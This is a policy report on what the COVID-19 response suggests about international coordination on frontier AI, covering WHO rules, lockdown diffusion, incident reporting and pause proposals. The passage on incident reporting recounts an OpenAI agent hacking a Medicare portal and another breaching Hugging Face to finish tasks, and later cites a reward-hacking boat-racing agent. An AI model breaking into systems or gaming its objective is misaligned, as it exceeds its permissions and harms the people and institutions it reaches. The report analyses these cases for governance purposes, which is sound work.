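# Lessons from COVID-19 for international coordination on AI

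## What did the pandemic response consist of, and what coordination on AI is proposed?

COVID-19 is an infectious respiratory disease first identified in Wuhan, China, in December 2019. Within months it had reached nearly every country, and by the official count it killed more than 7 million people. Governments closed schools and workplaces, shut borders and ordered whole populations to stay at home, measures that few of them had ever used in peacetime. People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) now cite that response when they argue about whether states and companies could agree to limit the development of frontier AI, the most capable general AI models at a given time. Some say the pandemic shows that countries can halt ordinary life within weeks once they recognize a danger. Others say it shows that states failed to cooperate even against a shared threat.

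### From the first reports to the end of the emergency

On 31 December 2019, health authorities in Wuhan announced a cluster of pneumonia cases with no known cause. China sealed off the city, home to about 11 million people, on 23 January 2020. On 30 January, the director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a "public health emergency of international concern", at the time the highest formal alert in global health.

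Most of the lockdowns began in March 2020. A lockdown is a legal order that closes workplaces, schools or public places, or keeps people at home. Italy imposed a national lockdown in the second week of March. Spain, France, the United Kingdom and India followed by the end of the month, as did California, New York and many other US states. Most governments eased the rules in the summer, and many brought them back when cases rose again in the autumn and winter.

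In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) describe national strategies that varied widely. Sweden relied largely on voluntary measures and personal responsibility. China pursued "zero-COVID", with mass screening, compulsory quarantine and tight limits on movement. New Zealand tried to eliminate the virus and had early success. According to the paper, vaccines and their high uptake finally brought the global fatality rate down sharply. Britain gave the first dose of a fully tested vaccine outside a trial on 8 December 2020, less than a year after the announcement in Wuhan. WHO ended the emergency on 5 May 2023, while the virus was still circulating.

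### WHO, its rules and the other actors

WHO is the UN agency for health. It gathers reports of disease, publishes guidance, sends experts to countries and brings governments together. It cannot fine a government, enter a country uninvited or order a border opened or closed. Its role in an outbreak comes from the International Health Regulations (IHR), binding treaty rules from 2005 that require states to watch for dangerous outbreaks and report them. WHO's members amended the IHR in 2024.

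When WHO learns of an outbreak that may threaten several countries, its director-general convenes an Emergency Committee of outside experts, which advises on whether the outbreak is an international health emergency. The director-general then decides whether to declare one and, if so, issues temporary recommendations on matters such as travel and screening, which states can disregard. WHO followed this procedure in 2020 and also issued a Strategic Preparedness and Response Plan and regular situation reports. But as Wilkinson and colleagues point out, national governments ended up managing the crisis, each in its own way.

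The "world" in "the world stopped" included individuals, governments, companies and international bodies, which played different roles in the response. Individuals stayed at home, wore masks and accepted vaccines, sometimes under orders and sometimes voluntarily. Governments controlled the police, the borders and public money. Companies sent their staff home, and a handful developed and made the vaccines, with heavy public backing in the United States. International bodies advised and convened governments and, through COVAX, which ran from 2020 to 2023, bought vaccines and shared them among countries.

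AI has the same four levels, but their relative importance differs. Wilkinson and colleagues write that, outside China's state-directed laboratories, private companies make the most consequential decisions about AI, and governments lack the computing resources, technical staff and legal authority to check the companies' models independently. Individuals matter less than in a pandemic, because giving up chatbots does almost nothing to slow the next model, while staying at home slows a virus a little.

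### What people propose for AI

Coordination here means that states or companies adjust their actions to one another by agreement, rather than independently acting alike. The most prominent current request for it comes from the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres. On 23 November 2026, at the close of an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, he called for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported in *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) that he urged member states to develop the framework within a year and to establish independent oversight. An AFP report in The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), gives the same deadline.

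*UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026), a UN news report carried by allAfrica, shows that the call itself was worded more softly, with Guterres asking states to "begin discussions". The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support for countries that could not otherwise implement these measures. None of it is binding yet. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to hold states to the one-year timeline.

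That list bundles together several requests that other people make separately, and they demand very different things of a government or a company.

The least demanding proposal is incident reporting, in which whoever builds or runs an AI system tells others when something goes wrong. The closest equivalent in health is the duty to report outbreaks under the IHR. Xinhua reported that Guterres, at Bridgetown, asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses so that countries could learn from one another. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) takes the idea further, using pandemic preparedness, nuclear safety and cybersecurity as models. It says that in all three fields the parties promise in advance to notify one another, use compatible procedures, and have a standing place to meet. The paper also argues that these arrangements developed over decades by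 trial and error, often after a disaster, whereas AI could do severe damage too quickly for anyone to learn that way.

Shared testing means that countries agree on how to find out whether a model is dangerous, so that laboratories can accept each other's results. Laboratories in the pandemic similarly needed a common way to identify the virus before their case counts could be compared. Guterres argued for shared testing in a July 2026 speech, saying that when countries align on how they test systems, measure risk and assign responsibility, "safety travels with the technology" (UNRIC, *From AI to 'killer robots'*). In November he told the Security Council that states should agree on common baselines for frontier AI and common methods to evaluate and verify its risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Shared testing does not by itself stop anyone from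 building a dangerous model.

Proposals to limit AI capability, up to a complete halt, invite comparison with lockdowns. This report uses "AI restraint" to mean any deliberate limit on how fast or how far companies and states develop frontier AI. At the mild end, Fortune (2026) reported in July that staff of several leading AI companies had signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for "pacing" development. The statement did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told the magazine that they did not want a pause.

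Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, both to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Eli Lifland writes for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The post responds to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who regards stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, Lifland would have development resume as slowly as the United States could manage without losing. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is nowhere near that long, so a slowdown by one country would probably not be enough.

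Parties to such an agreement might cheat, so it would need verification, which means checking a party's claims with evidence that the party does not control. Most proposals start with compute, meaning the computing power used to train and run AI models and the chips that supply it. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an essay on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), proposes a ban on advanced AI research under which governments would make sure that nobody was using AI chips to develop more capable systems. People could keep using today's chatbots. The better governments could tell permitted work from forbidden work, the less they would have to forbid. The essay also suggests off-switches in the chips and emergency shutdown procedures for large data centres, as a cheap extra margin of safety and not as a solution. *International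 Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, argues that states should verify compliance together because the supply chain for AI hardware is global and one country would struggle to do it alone. WHO had no comparable power to check governments' claims in 2020, since its experts could examine a site only if the government in charge let them in.

Finally, some proposals call for new institutions, and one has already been founded. China and 28 other countries established the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026, with a declared focus on the Global South, according to Tech Policy Press's *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*. The article contrasts this with the United States, which is making its AI policy through executive power and corporate plans, without a treaty. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes an emergency mechanism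 through which countries could jointly suspend risky experiments, halt the deployment of a model or freeze financial flows, and it cites the IHR Emergency Committee as the precedent. That committee is much weaker than the proposed mechanism, because it advises the director-general, who advises states, and neither can suspend or freeze anything.

### Two opposite lessons

People who worry about AI make the hopeful use of the analogy, mainly in online discussions. They argue that in early 2020, tests were scarce and nobody could tell who was infected, so the safest course was for everyone to avoid everyone else. Once testing and contact tracing had improved, governments could isolate the people at risk and let the others go about their business. They say researchers likewise cannot yet reliably tell a dangerous frontier AI system from a harmless one, so the sensible thing is to stop everything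 until they can. The obvious objection is that a halt means giving up whatever the next models would have brought. Supporters reply that lockdowns also required great sacrifices, which societies accepted to prevent deaths, and that a catastrophe from AI could be far worse. They add that the public went from doubt to action in a few weeks once the evidence about the virus was plain, so a detailed plan for an AI halt should be ready beforehand.

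*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) makes a related argument, proposing controls on compute as a "pause button" for AI. Its example is Operation Warp Speed, the US government programme of 2020 that helped deliver several vaccines within a year, when five to ten years would have been normal. The programme worked through existing agencies with new mandates and wide discretion, and the paper concludes that governments can act quickly and coordinate an industry without first building a new bureaucracy. However, Warp Speed made companies go faster, so it supports the claim that governments can act quickly more directly than the claim that they could pause AI.

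The Lancet Commission, a panel of experts that the medical journal *The Lancet* convened, reported in 2022 that the global response to the pandemic had failed at several levels. This finding supports those who cite the pandemic as a reason for pessimism about international coordination on AI. The failures, as Wilkinson and colleagues summarise them, included inadequate prevention, irrational policy, a lack of transparency, weak operational cooperation and an absence of international solidarity.

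Yudkowsky and Soares make this argument most forcefully. *Will there be warning shots?*, another essay on their book's website, addresses the common hope that a smaller AI disaster, a "warning shot", would make governments take the danger seriously. They argue that COVID-19 was a warning shot about dangerous pathogens. Biosecurity experts had worried for years about laboratory leaks, and especially about gain-of-function research, which Yudkowsky and Soares describe as aiming to make viruses more lethal or more virulent. Whether a leak caused the pandemic is still disputed, and they take no side. They think even a remote chance of it should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments, because few researchers do that work and society would lose little without it. When they wrote in August 2025, such research was continuing largely unfettered around the world, and they suspected that the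 politics had become harder. The world thus failed at an easier case than AI, since even after millions of deaths it did not ban research in a small and unprofitable field, and frontier AI is large and well funded.

Wilkinson and colleagues reach a similar judgment by comparing the pandemic with the financial crisis of 2007–08. In the financial crisis, banks failed in all the major economies at the same time, the mechanism was well understood, and central banks and finance ministries already had the powers they needed. In 2020, by contrast, governments argued over where the virus came from, expert advice became political, and states put their own vaccine supplies first. WHO was already weakened and had no means of enforcement, so it could not take charge. Wilkinson and colleagues call COVID-19 the "failure mode" that a response to an AI crisis has to avoid.

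None of these pessimists opposes international rules for AI. Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt, and they want governments to prepare for it now because they don't count on a disaster to convince people that it is needed. The Chatham House paper expresses doubt that much will be agreed before a crisis, so it proposes that states draft the treaties in advance, settle which risks are unacceptable, and give public AI safety institutes a formal role in an emergency.

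## Did early warnings lead to early action?

Governments had plenty of warning that a pandemic was coming. In *COVID-19* (2021), the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response counted 16 reports on how to prepare for the next pandemic, written by at least 11 high-level panels and commissions after the swine flu pandemic of 2009. WHO's director-general had set up the Independent Panel in 2020, at member states' request, to find out what had gone wrong. Governments never carried out most of the recommendations in the 16 reports. One of the earlier commissions had estimated that better preparation would cost $4.5 billion a year, while pandemics could cost more than $6 trillion over the century.

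Countries that were rated as well prepared did not reliably cope better with the pandemic. The United States had the highest overall score on the Global Health Security Index, an academic ranking of readiness, but the Independent Panel found that neither this index nor the official assessments predicted how well countries coped. The scores gave too little weight to political leadership and public trust.

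General warnings like these don't include a date, so a government can always put off acting on them for another year. The warning from Wuhan in December 2019, which was about a specific disease in a specific city, travelled quickly for the first few days.

### From the Wuhan hospitals to WHO

On 24 December, doctors in Wuhan sent a private laboratory a sample from a pneumonia patient who was not responding to the usual treatments. Three days later a hospital reported several unexplained cases to a district disease-control centre, according to a Chinese government white paper summarised in *Influence of Strategic Crisis Communication on Public Perceptions during Public Health Crises*. On 30 December the city's health commission sent its hospitals two urgent notices, and by the next morning a Chinese business news site had reported on one of them.

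WHO learned of the outbreak by three routes on 31 December. Taiwan's Centers for Disease Control saw the press reports and emailed WHO to ask for more information. A surveillance system that scans open sources picked up a machine translation of the article on ProMED, a website that tracks outbreaks. WHO's office in China also noticed a public bulletin from the Wuhan commission describing 27 cases. According to the chronology that the Independent Panel compiled from interviews and internal WHO documents, WHO found out from public sources and then had to ask the Chinese authorities for information. Many other accounts, including *Comparing the Scope and Efficacy of COVID-19 Response Strategies in 16 Countries*, state that the Chinese authorities informed WHO on 31 December. WHO made its first request on 1 January and asked for formal verification on 3 January, when Chinese officials briefed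 it on 44 cases. It alerted every government on 5 January.

The crucial fact that the disease spread from person to person took much longer to become public. There were signs of this by the end of December. But around 11 January, a member of the expert group that Beijing had sent to Wuhan announced that the spread was "controlled", and the Wuhan commission reported no evidence of person-to-person transmission. Thailand confirmed the first case outside China on 13 January. Chinese health experts did not say on national television that people, including health workers, were infecting each other until 20 January.

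Jennifer Welsh, writing for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, argues that WHO's own warnings about transmission came late largely because China delayed releasing its data. During the same weeks, senior WHO officials publicly praised China. Investigative reporters later found that WHO staff had private doubts and hoped that praise would bring out more information. Welsh argues that because states created and fund WHO, it is structurally vulnerable to pressure from governments that fear scrutiny.

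The Independent Panel also thought WHO had been too cautious with what it did know. WHO told countries that human-to-human transmission was possible, and waited for firmer evidence before going further. The Panel thought WHO should have told countries to assume such transmission until the evidence showed otherwise, and should do the same for any new respiratory pathogen. People who want to halt frontier AI until researchers can tell safe systems from dangerous ones want to reverse the burden of proof in a similar way. But a false alarm about a virus soon ends, because doctors can trace the first patients' contacts and see who falls ill. AI researchers have no equally decisive test, so a precautionary halt could last for years.

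### The divided committee and the lost month

WHO's Emergency Committee first met on 22 and 23 January, as China sealed off Wuhan. China had reported 830 cases and 25 deaths. The members split on whether to recommend declaring an international health emergency, and the director-general did not declare one. The Independent Panel later judged that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by that meeting. The split delayed the declaration by about a week. The director-general travelled to China, reconvened the committee and declared the emergency on 30 January, when 18 other countries had 98 cases between them.

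Governments then lost far more time than the committee had. On 30 January the committee said that it was "still possible to interrupt virus spread" if countries found cases early, isolated them and traced their contacts. Only a minority of countries seriously tried to do so. Many people missed the significance of the declaration, and calls grew for WHO to describe the outbreak as a "pandemic", a word that does not appear in the IHR. WHO did so on 11 March, when 114 countries had reported 118,000 cases. Many governments took concerted action only after that, often when their hospitals were already filling up.

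The Independent Panel called February 2020 "a lost month" and gave two reasons for the inaction. Most governments did not appreciate how serious the threat was or know how to respond. And with the consequences uncertain, waiting seemed less burdensome than acting.

Some governments did act on the warning. The Independent Panel studied the responses of 28 countries in depth, and those that acted before they were certain fared much better than those that waited. South Korea, Singapore, Thailand, Vietnam and New Zealand all tried to contain the virus aggressively. In east and south-east Asia, the 2003 SARS epidemic had left governments with clear chains of command and response plans they could adapt quickly. This suggests that warnings work best on people who have already suffered something similar. That is a problem for AI, because no government has yet been through an AI disaster on the scale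 of SARS.

### What a week's delay cost England

The fullest official account of one government's delay comes from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, whose *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* (November 2025) described the response of the country's four governments as repeatedly "too little, too late". Boris Johnson, then prime minister, chaired none of the government's emergency meetings in February 2020, and official activity slowed during the school half-term holiday, according to Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* (2025). Ministers asked people to isolate and keep their distance on 16 March and ordered a lockdown on 23 March. The Inquiry found that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, and that about 23,000 fewer people would then have died in England by 1 July.

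That number comes from a model that Knock, Whittles and colleagues describe in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (2021). The model divides the population by age, region and infection status (susceptible, incubating, infectious or recovered), and it represents care homes and hospitals separately. They fitted it to records of deaths, tests and hospital admissions, and to surveys of social contacts and of antibodies in blood. The fitted model gave 48,600 deaths in the first wave. They then moved the measures to earlier or later dates and reran the simulation.

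Knock and colleagues estimated that locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths to 25,600 (95% range 15,900 to 38,400). That is 23,000 fewer deaths, with a range of about 10,000 to 33,000. Locking down a week later would have increased deaths to 132,800. The effect is so large because infections were multiplying by a roughly constant factor each week, so later measures had to stop a much bigger epidemic. Knock and colleagues also cautioned that an earlier lockdown could have left more people susceptible and so made the second wave larger, unless the autumn restrictions had come earlier too.

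The Inquiry's executive summary presented the number with more confidence than this allows. In *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* (February 2026), the Office for Statistics Regulation objected to the statement that modelling had "established" the reduction. The summary had also credited the whole saving to the lockdown, but Neil Ferguson, one of the modellers, confirmed to the regulator that the scenario moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary accepted that "established" was too definitive but maintained that the finding on timing rested on all the evidence, not on one model.

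*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, which uses a second model, also estimates a large effect. Introducing measures a week earlier would have meant about 34,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 June and cut the time in full lockdown from 69 days to 35. An opinion piece in UnHerd (2025) called it "simply not credible" that a week could matter so much, and cited a meta-analysis in which lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3% on average. But an average over many countries does not establish what earlier action would have done in one of them during the fastest phase of growth. The critics have a point about attribution. Knock and colleagues let the transmission rate change at the dates of new policies, so their model attributes the effects of any voluntary changes in behaviour at the same time to those policies. The evidence that delay led to many deaths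 is good, but the exact number is uncertain.

The Inquiry also concluded that voluntary measures before 16 March might have shortened the lockdown or made it unnecessary. Some people similarly argue that agreeing on modest limits on AI early could avoid a drastic halt later. This argument depends on the danger compounding with delay, as infections did.

### The penalty for raising the alarm

A country that reports an outbreak starts to lose money almost at once, while most of the benefit goes to other countries, which gain time to prepare. South Korea had 185 cases and 38 deaths in a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease. The Independent Panel put the country's lost tourism revenue at $2.6 billion, or about $14 million per case. It also cited an estimate that SARS, which killed 774 people, caused $60 billion in economic losses. A government that expects losses like these has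 a reason to wait for more test results before reporting an outbreak.

The IHR were supposed to reassure such governments by ruling out needless restrictions on travel and trade. In January 2020 the Emergency Committee recommended no travel restrictions. By 23 March, 174 countries, territories and areas had imposed some, according to figures cited in *Canada’s response to international travel during COVID-19 pandemic*.

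South Africa in November 2021 is the clearest case of a country suffering for reporting promptly. Scientists in Botswana and South Africa found a heavily mutated form of the virus in samples taken that month. South Africa reported it to WHO on 24 November and announced it publicly the next day. Within hours, Britain said it would suspend flights from six southern African countries. WHO named the variant Omicron on 26 November, and by the end of the month the United States and the European Union had also imposed restrictions. South Africa's foreign ministry protested that these governments were punishing the country for its skill in genetic sequencing.

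The bans achieved little. Dutch health authorities soon found Omicron in samples from 19 and 23 November, so the variant had reached Europe before South Africa reported it. Britain dropped its travel restrictions in mid-December because Omicron was already spreading widely there. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry counted more than 30,000 deaths with COVID-19 in the UK between November 2021 and June 2022, even though Omicron was milder than earlier variants and much of the population had been vaccinated.

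The governments that closed their borders had some justification, because nobody knew yet how dangerous the variant was, and waiting for certainty had been the mistake of February 2020. The precaution that the Independent Panel wanted from governments can thus harm the country that gave the warning. Compensating that country for its losses would ease the conflict, but no such scheme existed in 2021.

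How much the fear of restrictions delays reporting is hard to measure. *Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, a study protocol, separates a state's capacity to detect an outbreak and report it to national level from its willingness to tell other countries. A lack of either can cause a late report, so lateness alone doesn't show that a state was unwilling to report. South Africa reported Omicron within days although it had every reason to expect a travel ban, so the fear does not always delay reporting. In Wuhan, news of the outbreak leaked within a day of the internal notices, but officials could still withhold what they knew about transmission.

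### Who reports when an AI system does damage?

For AI, the duty to report falls mainly on companies, and the laws are new and narrow. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the largest models 15 days to tell a state office about a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The term mostly covers incidents that kill or injure someone and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Neither law requires a company to warn a foreign government if the company's system has broken into that government's computers.

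Such a break-in happened in Australia early on 19 June 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. An AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) was researching medical spending inside the American company OpenAI, without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, the agent hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files.

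OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, during a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email a day and a half later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the break-in nine days after the email, three months after it happened. Up to 54 days of that time passed before OpenAI documented the break-in, and another 29 before it told anyone in Australia.

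The damage seems to have been small. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the portal held non-sensitive statistics and that investigators did not believe the agent had reached personal information (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems might also have been compromised, and that Albanese had complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the slow disclosure.

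Capacity and willingness can be distinguished here too. OpenAI may not have known for nearly two months what its agent had done. It took about a week to notice that another of its agents had broken into the technology firm Hugging Face. By then Hugging Face had contained the attack and the FBI knew about it, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. The 29 days after OpenAI documented the Medicare incident are harder to excuse, though the published documents do not show whether the cause was reluctance or ordinary slowness.

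After OpenAI disclosed the incident, a head of government publicly rebuked the company. The disclosure also led to a government taskforce and a rapid review, and strengthened the case for a dedicated AI safety law that Australia's government wants to introduce in 2027. Another company in the same position might be tempted to say nothing. South Africa's case was morally different because it had only discovered Omicron, whereas OpenAI's own agent did the hacking, and a penalty for that is fair. A sensible rule would therefore punish late reporting much more heavily than the incident itself. Governments also have reasons to keep quiet. According to Information Age, Australian officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

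An AI incident is also easier to conceal than an outbreak. Patients turn up in hospitals and journalists hear about them, which is how WHO learned of the Wuhan cases without a report from Beijing. The evidence of the Medicare breach was in OpenAI's records, and Services Australia began investigating only after the company emailed it. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reported that the agency's own plans acknowledged it could not compel outside organisations to share details of a data breach involving its credentials. The federal auditor recommended giving it that power for breaches involving Medicare or welfare identifiers. OpenAI said its agent had not taken any personal information or credentials, so even that power would probably not have covered this case.

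### Would a gradual arrival of advanced AI be safer?

AI researchers have long debated whether very capable AI will arrive suddenly (a "fast takeoff") or over several years (a "slow takeoff"). By one common definition, from the researcher Paul Christiano, a takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. (At 3% annual growth, a doubling takes about 23 years.) Many people find a slow takeoff reassuring because it leaves time to notice and fix problems. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, questioned this view in the first months of the pandemic.

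Krakovna (2020), in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, lists three expected advantages of a slow takeoff: experience with weaker systems, warning signs, and time to agree that the problem is serious. COVID-19 offered all three, and in Krakovna's view most institutions wasted them. They had experience from SARS, but its lessons did not carry over to a virus that spreads before people feel ill. Western countries had at least a month's warning from China, but most did not use it to stock up on protective equipment or expand testing. In March, people were still dismissing the disease as "just like the flu", and those who wanted to act early seemed to be panicking. Krakovna concluded that unless institutions improve, a slow takeoff may not be much safer than a fast one. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* is less pessimistic, concluding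 that a slow takeoff is more likely to end well overall, though not safer in every respect.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed that the response to COVID-19 had been poor but doubted that it said much about AI. Most institutions took about two months to act, from mid-January to mid-March. That was too slow for a virus, but Shah thought it would be more than fast enough for AI, where the relevant decisions would be spread over years. Shah also expected fewer new problems from AI. The pandemic brought unfamiliar ones, such as a worldwide shortage of masks, but the reasons AI systems pursue the wrong goals should stay much the same as the systems grow stronger, so people can study them in weak systems first. Developers can also refuse to deploy a dangerous AI system, whereas nobody can reliably prevent new diseases from appearing.

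Krakovna answered that anyone who expected a respiratory pandemic could have predicted the shortage of masks, and that governments could make pandemics less likely, for instance through stricter laboratory safety. Another participant argued that governments had mostly failed at simple problems they already understood. Shah conceded that this weakened the point about new problems but held to the other two points, and even thought the world could coordinate not to build AI if making it safe proved impossible. Another critic said the pandemic was more like a fast takeoff, because the virus appeared suddenly, whereas everyone would be able to see AI transforming the economy. Krakovna doubted that seeing it would be enough, because people with a harmless robot at home might take it as proof that the worries were overblown.

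In a later comment, Krakovna was a little more hopeful. The British government had delayed a lockdown against the Alpha variant in late 2020 because it did not want to "cancel Christmas", but governments generally moved faster against Omicron a year later. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry similarly found that all four UK governments repeated their earlier mistakes when Alpha emerged, but had learned enough by the Delta variant in 2021 to delay reopening while vaccination caught up. Governments did improve with practice, but only after several deadly waves of the same virus within about a year.

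Events since 2020 have borne out part of what Shah expected. There has been time to act, yet more than six years after Krakovna's post, the UN Secretary-General was still asking states to "begin discussions" on a framework for AI risks. Shah also foresaw that AI might produce no single crisis to push governments to move faster, which makes the slow pace less surprising, though still worrying. The underlying faults have stayed recognisable too. Shah's example was an AI system that went in circles collecting boosts in a boat-racing game instead of finishing the race. The Medicare agent similarly broke into a server to finish a research task. Both systems pursued their goals in ways their makers had not intended. Researchers had known about this kind of failure for nearly ten years but still had not reliably prevented it.

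The Medicare case counts most against Shah's third point, that developers can catch a dangerous system before they deploy it. The agent was an internal OpenAI system that had not been released to the public, but it could already reach government websites on the other side of the world. Safety checks that applied only at release would not have stopped it.

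## Why did countries lock down without a treaty, and would they restrain AI for the same reason?

In March 2020, governments that had done little in February closed schools and workplaces at almost the same time. Nobody had arranged this, no treaty required it, and WHO had no power to order it. How it happened matters for AI, because a step that each country will take on its own is much easier to get than one that depends on an agreement.

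### Two weeks in March

*Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) examines when 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted restrictions between 15 January and 30 March 2020. It uses a daily record of government measures kept by researchers at Oxford. Almost 80% of these countries adopted the same four restrictions within two weeks. The countries differed widely in the age of their populations, the capacity of their hospitals and how far the virus had spread, so one would have expected them to act at different times.

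Countries may have locked down together because the same threat reached them all at once, or because they copied one another. To tell these explanations apart, Sebhatu and colleagues used an event history model, which estimates how quickly countries take a step and what speeds them up or slows them down. They measured time from each country's first confirmed case. The data contained 138 nationwide adoptions of five measures: closing schools, closing workplaces, cancelling public events, limiting movement and running public information campaigns. The model accounted for each country's reported deaths, hospital beds, wealth, inequality, age structure and population density. If governments had looked only at their own situation, their neighbours' decisions should have made no difference.

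Each earlier adoption of a measure in the same region raised a country's rate of adopting it by 32% (95% range 13% to 54%), so five earlier adopters would roughly quadruple the rate. Adoptions across the whole OECD had a similar but weaker effect. A country's own death toll was a poor predictor of adoption. Densely populated countries acted much faster, and countries with more hospital beds waited longer. WHO's use of the word "pandemic" on 11 March does not explain the pattern, since allowing for it did not change the main results.

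More democratic countries were slightly slower to act, though that effect is barely distinguishable from zero. They were also more influenced by their neighbours. The fitted coefficients imply that one more adopter nearby raised the adoption rate by about half in a country scoring 90 out of 100 for electoral democracy, and hardly at all in a country scoring 60.

When nobody knows whether a costly policy works, governments treat each other's decisions as a kind of evidence. Those decisions also give them political cover. Sebhatu and colleagues quote the epidemiologist John Ioannidis, who wrote that each adoption created pressure elsewhere "under fear of being accused of negligence". The evidence for lockdowns was thin at the time. One of the studies that politicians cited most, a simulation that Imperial College London released on 16 March, warned of very large uncertainties about both the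 virus and the measures.

The study cannot fully separate imitation from responses to the same outbreak, because viruses also spread between neighbours and official death counts lag behind infections. A government that closed its schools three days after the country next door may have been reacting to the same wave. Using confirmed cases instead of deaths gave the same results, but early testing missed most cases. The evidence that governments watched one another is good, but it is less certain how much of the timing was pure imitation.

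### Borrowing is not agreeing

In *International Cooperation Failures in the Face of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Welsh distinguishes four ways in which states dealt with one another. In policy competition, governments put their own people first and hardly consult each other, as when they fought over scarce protective equipment and test kits. In policy diffusion, or borrowing, one government uses another's experience to inform its own decisions, often without speaking to it. Western governments at first seem to have tracked South Korea's response only through public sources. In policy coordination, states agree to take particular actions together, usually under a common rule or standard. Policy cooperation adds lasting political commitments, which each state makes in return for the others'.

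Welsh describes the first six months of the pandemic as mostly "emulation rather than conscious coordination". Governments early in their outbreaks watched countries further along and adopted versions of what seemed to work there. Coordination, such as joint research on treatments and shared vaccination targets, came later and was limited.

Governments could have coordinated lockdowns through the G7 or the G20, but neither group set a common date or threshold, and by the time they met it would have made little difference. Ministers of the G7, the group of large rich democracies, met by video on 25 March, when much of Europe had already locked down. They issued no joint statement and reportedly could not agree on what to call the disease, because Trump administration officials wanted "Wuhan virus". The leaders of the G20, whose countries produce 80% of the world's output, met in late March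 and promised to coordinate public health measures, support WHO and put $5 trillion into the world economy.

Because governments had made no promises to each other, they could set their own policies, and some differed from the rest. Sweden capped public gatherings at 500 people and later at 50, and moved older pupils to remote teaching, but it kept schools open for younger children and never ordered people to stay at home. New Zealand began a strict national lockdown on 25 March, four days before its first death from the disease. It had eliminated the virus by June and kept pursuing elimination until October 2021, when the Delta variant had got past its controls. China kept its zero-COVID policy until December 2022, long after most countries had lifted nearly all their restrictions, and dropped it soon after street protests.

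These governments could choose such different policies because each policy mostly helped or harmed the country that adopted it. Neighbours who disapproved could also protect themselves. When the other Nordic countries began to reopen their borders in June 2020, they kept restrictions on travellers from Sweden. But if a country refused to join an AI slowdown, others could not protect themselves by closing their borders, because its AI systems could reach them over the internet and give it a military advantage.

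### Two countries, two decisions

A small example makes the difference in incentives clearer. The numbers are only illustrative.

In a simple example, two similar countries are each deciding whether to lock down. A lockdown does 3 units of harm to the country that imposes it and prevents 8 units of harm there. Each country also gains 2 units if the other locks down, because fewer infected travellers arrive. If both lock down, each gets 8 + 2 − 3 = 7. If only one does, it gets 8 − 3 = 5 and the other gets 2. If neither does, both get 0.

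If a country's neighbour locks down, locking down too is worth 7 to the country and staying open is worth 2. If the neighbour stays open, locking down is worth 5 and staying open is worth 0. Locking down is better in both cases, so the country doesn't need a treaty or a promise from its neighbour.

That conclusion depends on the 8. Critics who think lockdowns saved few lives would use a much lower number. If a lockdown averted harm worth only 2 at home, each country would get 1 if both locked down, −1 if it alone did, and 2 if only its neighbour did. Neither would lock down, although both would be better off if both did. Reporting an outbreak presents the same problem, which is why states wrote a duty to report into the IHR rather than rely on self-interest alone.

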